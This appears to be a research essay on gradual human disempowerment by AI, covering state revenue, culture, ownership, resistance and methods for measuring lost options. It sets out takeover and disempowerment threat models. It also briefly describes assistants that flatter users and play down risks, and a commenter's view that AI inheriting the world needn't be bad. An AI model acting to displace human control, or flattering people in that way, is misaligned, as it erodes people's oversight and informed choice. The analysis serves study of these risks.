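A government needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Each of these roles also gives people a way to resist.

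Suppose a government collects $120 billion a year, of which $90 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that stopped those taxes for a month would cost it $7.5 billion. Later, $110 billion comes from taxes on AI companies' profits and only $10 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending. The same strike would now cost the government about $0.8 billion, so people would have to strike for nine months to cause the same loss. They may be as free to strike as before, but a strike now has little chance of changing what the government does.

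Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, whose governments are funded largely by oil or other resources and so depend less on productive citizens. Many such governments neglect or repress their people. Norway doesn't, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that a government funded by AI profits could still spend them generously on its people, but would have one less reason to. AI could also reduce a government's dependence on its people further than oil does, since even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

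Elections could continue through all of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Today, a shopkeeper who wants to challenge a licensing rule has some chance of finding an official who understands it and can change it. If nobody in the office can explain the rule without consulting the AI system that drafted it, her chance of getting it changed depends on that system.

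### Culture

Until recently, every story, norm and political idea needed people to think of it and pass it on. This limited how harmful a successful idea could be, since a movement that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, mostly criticises the argument but considers this one of its best points. Cultures have had to keep people alive and productive to avoid being replaced by other cultures. If AI systems can invent ideas, spread them and do the work, an idea could thrive even if it harms people.

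People become less able to influence what others believe and value. A woman who writes on her town's website about a planned bypass can change some minds if her neighbours read her articles. If each neighbour gets an endless supply of AI-written articles matched to his tastes, she can still publish, but fewer neighbours will see her work.

Davidson replies that people would still decide what to read and watch. Some would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, but others would see how badly those people were doing and copy those who chose better. A commenter on his post adds that volume may not matter much. Suppose groups that favour human control pay for 1% of AI-written content and their opponents pay for the rest. If 1% is enough to make something about as engaging as anything can be, readers can pick the side they like.

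Kulveit answers that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence what some of the richest people in the world think. This is a fair point against the idea that whoever has the money controls culture, but it doesn't show that AI-made culture would turn people against their own interests. Readers also have some defence as long as they can find the woman's article when they look for it.

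### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

Suppose a transport union has 100,000 members who each pay $200 a year. This $20 million pays for lawyers, a research office and a magazine. After companies automate most of the driving, the union has 20,000 members and $4 million, so it closes the research office and the magazine. When the government drafts a law on driverless lorries, the companies send forty experts and the union sends one. The law makes automation easier, more members lose their jobs, and fewer people hear the drivers' side. The drivers' loss of bargaining power at work has reduced their political and cultural influence, which then causes further losses at work.

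People might try to use one system to repair another. For instance, the state could tax AI companies to support everyone who loses a job, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend more on the state at a time when the state depends less on them.

Davidson asks why the same connections couldn't keep things good, since they start out fairly good. Voters with money and a free press can correct a bad law, and a good law protects their money and their press. Both patterns are possible, and a simple calculation shows what decides between them. Let g be the further loss that comes back, by way of politics and culture, from each point of influence that people lose in the economy. The total loss is then

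1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is less than 1.

An initial loss of one point grows to a total of two if g is 0.5, and to ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. Nobody has measured anything like g, and it could differ between countries and change over time.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a version of the spiral in which governments attend to visible crises, hand slower problems to AI and gradually lose the experts who could have judged its work. People keep voting throughout the simulation, but their capacity to challenge decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Rules that let people contest decisions and protect attention to important problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures aren't a forecast,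 because they depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how human capacity erodes, and real governments sometimes rebuild expertise after a failure.

### Teams of people and AI

People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. Sharma and colleagues use this point to connect harm to individuals with gradual disempowerment. If human-AI teams are faster or more capable than people working alone, but their output misrepresents the values of the people in them, then a growing share of the work that shapes the economy and culture will express values that nobody holds.

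Suppose a town has two newspapers with two reporters each. The reporters at the first write four careful stories a week. The reporters at the second use AI to publish forty, in a harsher tone than either of them would choose, and have no time to rewrite them. Because readers click on these stories, advertisers move to the second paper and the first one closes. The reporters at the second paper are situationally disempowered, because their published work doesn't fit their values. The reporters at the first paper were never disempowered in that sense, but they have lost the option of making a living from the kind of journalism they believe in, and readers have lost the option of buying it.

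This hypothesis depends on two conditions. The distortions must mostly point the same way, since harshness in one team and excessive politeness in another might cancel out, and customers must either not notice or not mind. There is a little evidence for the first condition, since all three assistants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted people's priorities in the same direction, though only briefly. The second is less certain, because a third newspaper could attract readers who dislike the harsh tone by using AI too and editing its output better.

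### Whether ownership could replace work

People could live off the income from AI systems even if those systems did the work. Davidson accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could add more systems so quickly that competition might drive their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would not have to understand what their companies were doing to benefit from them. In an online discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, a commenter observes that shareholders seldom know what happens inside their companies, yet the companies mostly work for their benefit.

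Davidson therefore thinks power is more likely to concentrate in a few people than to be lost by everyone. Most of the ways all of humanity could lose power require *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users don't share. He guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

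That is a serious objection to claim 6, but if the nurse owns almost no shares, she loses her bargaining power whether it passes to machines or to a few hundred shareholders. The concentration of power that Davidson expects would itself be structural disempowerment on a huge scale.

Spreading the ownership would help more. In Davidson's sketch, the state taxes AI, gives everyone money, makes them invest it and lets them spend only the returns. At a return of 5%, someone with $400,000 would receive $20,000 a year without further government help. Kulveit objects that property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend on it more. Davidson doesn't see why they would depend on it more than people do today, since wages depend on the state too. The best answer is another commenter's point that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't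 starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. A person's ability to work is hard to confiscate, and other people have a reason to look after it.

Access to investments is a more immediate problem. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone else replied that such restrictions apply to AI systems too. The restrictions therefore give AI no advantage over people, though they do favour people who are already rich.

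### Votes and laws in a society that doesn't need workers

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They vote in large numbers, and governments often hesitate to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in countries that still need younger people's work, so their example can't show how well votes would protect a population whose work nobody needed.

Kulveit doubts that formal authority survives once real power has gone. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, through a body whose predecessors go back to the 13th century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. Two commenters draw the opposite lesson from this history, arguing that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew this. If the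 comparison holds, people would lose power to AI only after a fight that everyone could see. The history also suggests that a title protects its holder only as long as he has something others need, which is closer to Kulveit's view.

Much depends on whom a government's AI systems obey. If they obey the president personally, Kulveit argues, the country is heading towards dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving decisions they can't judge. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' instructions, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its citizens. The systems could also answer to ministers for some things and to parliament and the courts for others, much as civil servants do now. This seems possible, but people could secure it more easily while governments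 still need their cooperation.

Davidson also expects leaders to stop the process out of self-interest, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them. He then makes the best case he can for the other side by imagining about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that sell products based on their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so fewer firms offer candid ones. People who want the truth become a minority, and the rest take their warnings as insults. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks change on such a scale is unlikely. A co-author of Kulveit's adds that some leaders may accept the loss knowingly. Someone might take a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI do as it likes afterwards, and leaders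 who refuse such bargains may lose out to those who accept.

Laws could deliberately keep people necessary. Juries already do this, since they are an inefficient way to decide whether someone is guilty but require the prosecutor to persuade twelve people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, tracking how much influence people still have, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and act as fast as the systems they deal with. Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for people even where AI decides better, because people who never make such decisions lose the ability to make them.

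These rules have drawbacks. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since the 1950s has found statistical prediction to be more accurate than human judgement in some fields, and would like society to benefit from it. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. A country that kept people in charge of everything might also fall behind its rivals. These drawbacks would be much smaller if people kept only the few decisions that allow them to hold power to account, such as whether to imprison someone, start a war or change the election rules, and left tasks such as reading X-rays to AI.

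### Resistance, and countries that go different ways

The people in these scenarios do little to shape what happens to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

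Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results. Expectations could matter as much as the technology. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke a reaction strong enough to change AI's course, a turning point Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. People who hear predictions of gradual disempowerment might therefore act to prevent it.

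The critique shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, and in the earlier calculation, resistance lowers g. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can entrench whoever is in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupts them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

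The main difficulty is that people may need to respond before they lose the means to do so. The writers could stop production because the studios needed scripts. Had they waited until the studios no longer did, they could have struck for a year without result. Davidson thinks society can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun and people will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Waiting is sensible when a problem leaves people's means of responding intact. But gradual disempowerment threatens those means, including strikes, tax boycotts and reluctant officials, so people might understand the problem better while becoming less able to act on it. Different national paths reduce the danger, since a country that preserved people's influence could serve as a model for others, provided it could still compete with them.

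### Whether losing power is always bad

Some losses of power are welcome. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that it is one thing for a cruel dictator to lose control of a society and another for a democratic public to lose it. He deliberately leaves open how bad disempowerment is, and his subject is AI systems that actively seize power. But he distinguishes three conditions that are useful here too:

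- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer has much influence over the direction of civilisation.

The people who grew eleven times richer while their share of the wealth fell to half were heading toward disenfranchisement but not incapacitation. Bales imagines a more extreme case in which people run a flourishing Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Some would hesitate to call this disempowerment. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have a larger say. But Bales points out that this wouldn't mean people should create such a situation while they still have the choice.

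A commenter on Beren Millidge's post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* defends the more radical view that peaceful disempowerment needn't be bad. Parents expect their children to inherit the world, and AI systems may deserve to inherit it as well. Aristocrats in the 18th century could have tried to block the industrial revolution to keep their rank, and few people now wish they had.

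The comparison works only if AI systems can have good lives, and nobody knows whether they can. The fall of the aristocracy also gave most people more options, whereas gradual disempowerment would leave most people with fewer. Even those who expect AI to govern well should want a way to take power back in case they are wrong. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of power effectively irreversible, which is the best reason to worry about it even if the early stages are pleasant.

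### What has happened to young workers

The argument depends on AI replacing human labour on a very large scale. The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mainly concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI cannot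 explain the whole decline.

AI may well have kept some young people from getting a first job in the career they wanted. They have lost a real option, but this is very different from a society that doesn't need its people. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of a country's workforce and AI eliminated 19% of their jobs, employers would need only about 0.4% fewer people, even if none of those affected found other work. A general strike would do almost as much damage as before, and the government would collect almost as much tax on wages. A 24-year-old who can't get hired as a programmer and becomes an electrician still has an employer who needs her, and she still earns, spends, pays taxes and votes.

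The losses could matter more later. Senior programmers, lawyers and accountants learned their judgement in junior jobs. If companies stop hiring juniors, in fifteen years few people may be able to tell when an AI system has made a mistake, and everyone else will find it hard to overrule the system.

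## How to study whether options have been lost

To establish that people have lost an option, researchers need to know what happens when someone tries to use it. Employment figures for young people, for example, show how many got jobs but not which jobs they could have got. A full study has six steps: name the option and the people who might lose it, include people who don't use the AI system, choose a baseline, measure the options before and after, rule out other causes, and find out whether anyone can reverse the loss.

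### A benefits office, step by step

Suppose a country has 40 offices that decide housing benefit claims. In January, 20 of them introduce an AI agent to handle complaints about refusals. The other 20 plan to do the same a year later. One office refuses Rosa's claim because her landlord has died and nobody can sign the form that proves her rent. The rules allow an official, but not the agent, to accept bank statements instead.

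The researchers first *name the option*, which is "getting an official who can make exceptions to review a refusal within 30 days". The time limit matters because a review after Rosa's eviction won't keep her in her flat. The twenty offices with the agent refuse 10,000 claims a year. About 9,000 of these claims need only a simple correction, such as adding a missing payslip. The other 1,000 need an exception, as Rosa's does, and the people who made them might lose the option.

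The next step is to *include non-users*. Of the 10,000, 6,000 use the agent, 2,500 write or visit, and 1,500 do nothing. The agent's transcripts would cover only the 6,000 and leave out someone who posts a letter and gets an answer from the same software. The researchers therefore draw their sample from the list of refusals. Even that list omits people who never claimed because a neighbour told them it was hopeless, and the researchers could find them only by surveying households.

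The *baseline* depends on what the researchers want to know. They can compare the offices with their own past to see how claimants' situation has changed, or with offices that don't have the agent to better estimate how much the agent contributed. To find out whether the loss was necessary, they would need some offices that have the agent and also keep an official.

To measure the option, researchers pick 400 people at random each year from those who need an exception in each group of offices, and help all of them ask for a review. Counting how many people saw an official isn't enough, because some never asked. People probably do better with help than alone, but the help is the same in both years and both groups. The table shows how many got a review in time.

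| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the agent | 62% | 23% | −39 points |
| Offices still without it | 60% | 51% | −9 points |

An average review rate of 23% could mean that everyone's chances are poor, or that 14 offices review 5% of cases and six review 65%. In the second case, people at the 14 offices have more or less lost the option, while people at the other six have lost nothing. The researchers should therefore report each office's rate as well as the average.

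*Ruling out other causes* starts with the nine points that the other offices lost. A budget cut that year reduced staff everywhere. If the agent's offices would also have lost nine points because of the cut, the agent accounts for the remaining 30. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 21 to 39 points plausible, and differences between offices widen that range. The researchers should also check that the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, since offices that were already losing staff may have been the keenest to adopt the agent. Ideally, the ministry would draw lots to decide which offices get the agent first.

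The agent may also affect offices that don't use it, a difficulty the ten banks illustrate. People who can't get a review at their own office may try one that still has officials, which lengthens the queue there. The agent would then have caused part of the nine-point fall at those offices, and subtracting all nine points would understate its effect. Comparing offices near the agent's offices with more distant ones would help detect this. But once the last twenty offices adopt the agent, no unaffected office remains for comparison, even though the loss may be greatest then.

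Finally, the researchers *check whether the loss can be reversed*. Suppose the ministry restores officials at two offices after a year. One rehires its former staff, and within two months 58% of people get a review. The other hires newcomers who don't yet know which exceptions the rules allow, and only 35% do. The loss can still be reversed, but that will get harder as former officials find other work. The researchers should also record how many people ask for a review without help, because those who have heard that nobody answers may not try again.

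### Counting options

The benefits study follows one option. Judging a person's whole option set requires a way to compare sets, and the simplest is to count. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu worked out which assumptions lead to counting. They use three axioms:

- *Simple anonymity*: all sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
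- *Simple strict monotonicity*: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Simple independence*: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. Take four options, a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom. Adding b to both shows that {a, b} and {b, c} do too. {b} and {d} also offer equal freedom, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, and the same holds for any two pairs of options. By monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than one. Repeating the argument for larger sets gives the general result.

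Before the change, Rosa could ask an official for a review or resubmit her form. Now she can resubmit the form, or contact the agent by chat, by phone or through an app. She has four options instead of two, but none of the four can get her an exception. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the principle of counting options naive.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) traces the problem to anonymity. Even with weaker versions of the other two axioms that few people would dispute, anonymity leaves only three ways to rank sets of options: by counting the options, by counting them up to some maximum, or by treating all sets as equal. The axiom makes sense if researchers can't tell good options from bad ones, but anyone who knows why the office refused Rosa's claim can tell which option she needed.

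Some of the inflated count comes from duplicates. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) treats two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them whatever her preferences. If chat, phone and app all lead to the same decision and claimants don't care which they use, the three count as one option, much as under Pettit's rule. Rosa then has two options before the change and two after it, so the count no longer shows a gain, but it still doesn't show her loss.

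Basteck and Lojkine also account for the fact that people's options depend on what others do, which ordinary counting ignores. They define a person's *menu* as all the outcomes she could bring about by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, for example, both outcomes are on her menu only if her vote would decide the result. If an official reviews the first ten requests each week, a review is on Rosa's menu when nine people have asked before her, but not when ten have. Researchers who sent hundreds of people to one office in the same week would therefore create the shortage they were trying to measure. The formal results apply only where nobody gains by misstating what they want, so they wouldn't cover an office that gives priority to people who describe their case as urgent.

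### What the options are worth

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) argued that measuring people's freedom requires judging the value of what they are free to do. His *capability approach* applies this to people's lives. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as eating well or getting around town. A person's *capability* is their freedom to choose between different combinations of functionings. If two people own identical bicycles but one has a disability that prevents him from riding, they don't have the same ability to get around. Likewise, two claimants may both have the agent's phone number, but it is of little use to the one who can't hear.

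The approach also helps researchers decide when ordinary statistics are good enough. Sen used life expectancy to compare people's freedom to live a long life. In 1984, income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Life expectancy measures what happened to people, but it is a reasonable guide to their options because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. For the same reason, evictions are fairly good evidence of whether people can keep their homes. The number of conversations with officials is much weaker evidence of whether people can speak to one, since many people would rather not.

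Another way to account for value is to judge a set of options by its best one. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. By this measure, she is as free when engineering is the only job open to her as when she can also choose from many other good jobs. Sen objects that she has less freedom when engineering is her only option, even if she would have chosen it anyway. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, notes that it is controversial whether freedom of choice has value in itself, though few people deny that it tends to help people get better outcomes.

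A study of AI can avoid much of this dispute, because unused options also matter to people who don't know what they will need. Foster describes a comparison for such cases, in which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. A tenant can't know whether her next claim will fail over a missing payslip or a dead landlord. If the office replaces its officials with the agent, she does better in the payslip case and worse in the landlord case, so the comparison doesn't rank the two arrangements. If the office adds the agent and keeps the officials, she does better in the payslip case and no worse in the landlord case, so her freedom has clearly grown.

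These measures give different results for Rosa, as do empowerment in bits and systemic rejection.

| Measure | Result for Rosa | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Rises from two to four, or stays at two without duplicates | Ignores whether any of them would help |
| Best option | Gets worse | Ignores options she may need later |
| Capabilities | She may no longer be able to keep her home | Researchers must judge which capabilities matter |
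| Empowerment | Falls from 0.43 to 0.13 bits, if her only choice is whether to ask for a review | Ignores how much she cares about the result |
| Systemic rejection | Depends on whether every other office or fund she tries also turns her down | Of little use where there is only one place to apply |

Reporting several of these measures separately is usually better than combining them. Common mistakes in measuring power, according to *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues), include treating it as a single number and equating it with resources such as money. For the benefits office, the most useful figure is probably still the share of people like Rosa who get a review when they ask.

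### Choosing a design

Researchers often can't carry out all six steps in one study, because no single institution has the necessary data. Five designs cover different parts of the problem.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Whose data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked records | Whether the same people fail at one institution after another | Leaves out people who never applied | Several institutions' records, or those of a vendor they share |
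| Audits with test applications | How an institution treats applicants who differ in one respect | Seldom goes beyond the first answer | The researchers create their own |
| Staggered adoption | How much of a change is due to the AI system | Misleads if the effects spread to places without it | Adoption dates, and the same results from every place |
| Simulations | How a loss could arise, and what might happen once everyone adopts | Depends on the assumptions | Nobody's, though real data make it more realistic |
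| Surveys over time | What people want, try and give up | People drop out or misremember | The participants', and a list from which to sample them |

*Linked records* come closest to showing all the options a person has. In the benefits example, a statistics office could match refusals with eviction cases and applications to charities to see whether people who failed to get a review found help elsewhere. But institutions may have little reason to share records that could embarrass them, and the pymetrics study was possible only because the vendor agreed to it. A landlord or lender who obtained a database tracking poor people from one office to another could also use it to turn them away. The statistics office could reduce this risk by doing the matching itself and publishing only totals.

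Researchers can run *audits* even when a company or ministry refuses to cooperate. The researchers who sent 83,000 invented job applications didn't need the employers' records. But an invented applicant can't play pymetrics' games, and an invented benefit claim may be illegal and would take officials' time away from real claimants. That is why the researchers in the example helped real people with refusals they had received.

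Of the five methods, *staggered adoption* best separates the effect of AI from other changes, especially if the order is random. Where adoption wasn't staggered, researchers can look for a chance difference between places, such as the weather in the study of Chinese protests. *Simulations* are most useful for studying what happens once all 40 offices have the agent, which staggered adoption can't measure. Researchers could use the results measured in the first 20 offices to model how queues change as the remaining officials disappear.

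*Surveys over time* can reach people who appear in no institution's records. Following the same people matters because results from two separate samples can differ either because people changed their minds or because different people answered. But people who lose their homes are hard to find again, so the survey can undercount evictions. If 100 of 1,000 participants are evicted and 60 of them stop responding, the remaining 940 will include only 40 who were evicted, or about 4%, when the true figure is 10%.

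### Counting what people do

Records of behaviour are much easier to get than evidence about options, so researchers may be tempted to infer options from behaviour. But people may talk to officials less often even though they still can. People can also lose an option without changing their behaviour. A woman who has always used the website will keep using it after the last official leaves, so her behaviour won't show that she has lost a way to challenge a refusal.

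*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dating from 1980 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that used AI, from early machine learning to chatbots, and found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations.

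To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were drawing on the same popular results without building on each other's work.

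These figures compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and more than 99% of the papers were in the second group. They don't show that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower, although the paper's summary can give that impression. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, so some of the difference may reflect which topics suit AI.

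Even if scientists really do study a narrower range of topics, they may have chosen to leave the others rather than lost the option to study them. Suppose 20 of 100 geologists used to study how a rare kind of rock forms, a subject with few data, and only five do now. If a good grant proposal on the subject still succeeds one time in four, the other 15 have kept the option and chosen something else. If funders now want large datasets and such a proposal succeeds one time in a hundred, the geologists have lost the option, including any who never wanted to use AI. Researchers could distinguish these cases from funders' records of successful and rejected proposals, but not from published papers.

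Another of the study's findings is closer to a loss of options. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If this pattern spreads, young scientists may find fewer places to start. But AI might also allow more small teams to form, so researchers would need to count vacancies and applicants across a whole field. Junior scientists who used AI were also somewhat more likely to go on to lead a project, although the evidence is weak in several fields.

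### Leaving out new options

A study that looks only for losses will probably find some, so researchers should report both gains and losses for each group before combining the groups. In the benefits example, suppose the agent raises the share of simple mistakes that the offices correct within 30 days from 70% to 90%. That helps 1,800 of the 9,000 people who need only a correction. Among the 1,000 who, like Rosa, need an exception, the number who could get a review by asking falls from 620 to 230. A report on Rosa's group alone would miss the 1,800 people who gained. An overall success rate would rise from 69% to 83% and hide the 390 who could no longer get a review.

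AI has opened new options in science. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out by experiment. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. They have found no evidence so far of a corresponding increase in early-stage drug development.

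This is the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe, but the two findings are compatible. Many AI tools need plentiful data and so attract researchers to subjects that already have it, whereas AlphaFold supplied information about proteins that had little. Hill and Stein also measure what researchers do, so the size of the increase doesn't show how many gained an option. But the option is easy to identify, because biologists can now look up predicted structures that weren't available before.

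### People who have stopped wanting what they can't get

Asking people whether they miss an option may not show whether it matters, because, as Sen warns, people in bad circumstances often come to terms with them. A disabled man who can't get around may be content and take pleasure in small things, so measuring his satisfaction would not show how little he can do. Likewise, Rosa may have stopped imagining that an official could help, and so say she doesn't want to see one.

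Suppose that before an AI agent is introduced, 40% of claimants say they would like to speak to an official, and two years later 15% do. Those who no longer ask for an official may be happy with the agent, or they may have given up. To find out, researchers could send a randomly chosen group of claimants a letter offering an appointment with a named official at a set time. If 35% come, many of the people who said they didn't want an official probably just didn't expect to get one. If 10% come, most of the people who said this seem content without one.

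People can also feel that they have gained power when their options have hardly changed. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. It drew on video diaries and on interviews at home or at work between April and June 2025. Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and this feeling seemed to keep them using it even when it made serious mistakes. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it with ten hours left before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more in the rest of her life, including in leaving a religious cult.

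People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. This could mean that AI helps people with the fewest options most, or that they have more reason to hope it will. Beacock and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain was real, because they relied mainly on what participants told them. Some participants described practical results, including a parent who said they had learned enough about autism to judge whether specialists were any good. But participants generally didn't feel more able to influence the job market, the government or AI itself, and one described feeling powerless.

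Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the research. The study also recruited people who already used AI heavily, so it can't show how people fare without it or why others stopped. Its results are better evidence of why people keep using chatbots than of what chatbots do to their options. With a chatbot's help, Rosa might write a clear and confident appeal and feel more in control than she has for months. But if the benefits office then passes the appeal to an agent that can't make exceptions, her chance of keeping the flat is no better.
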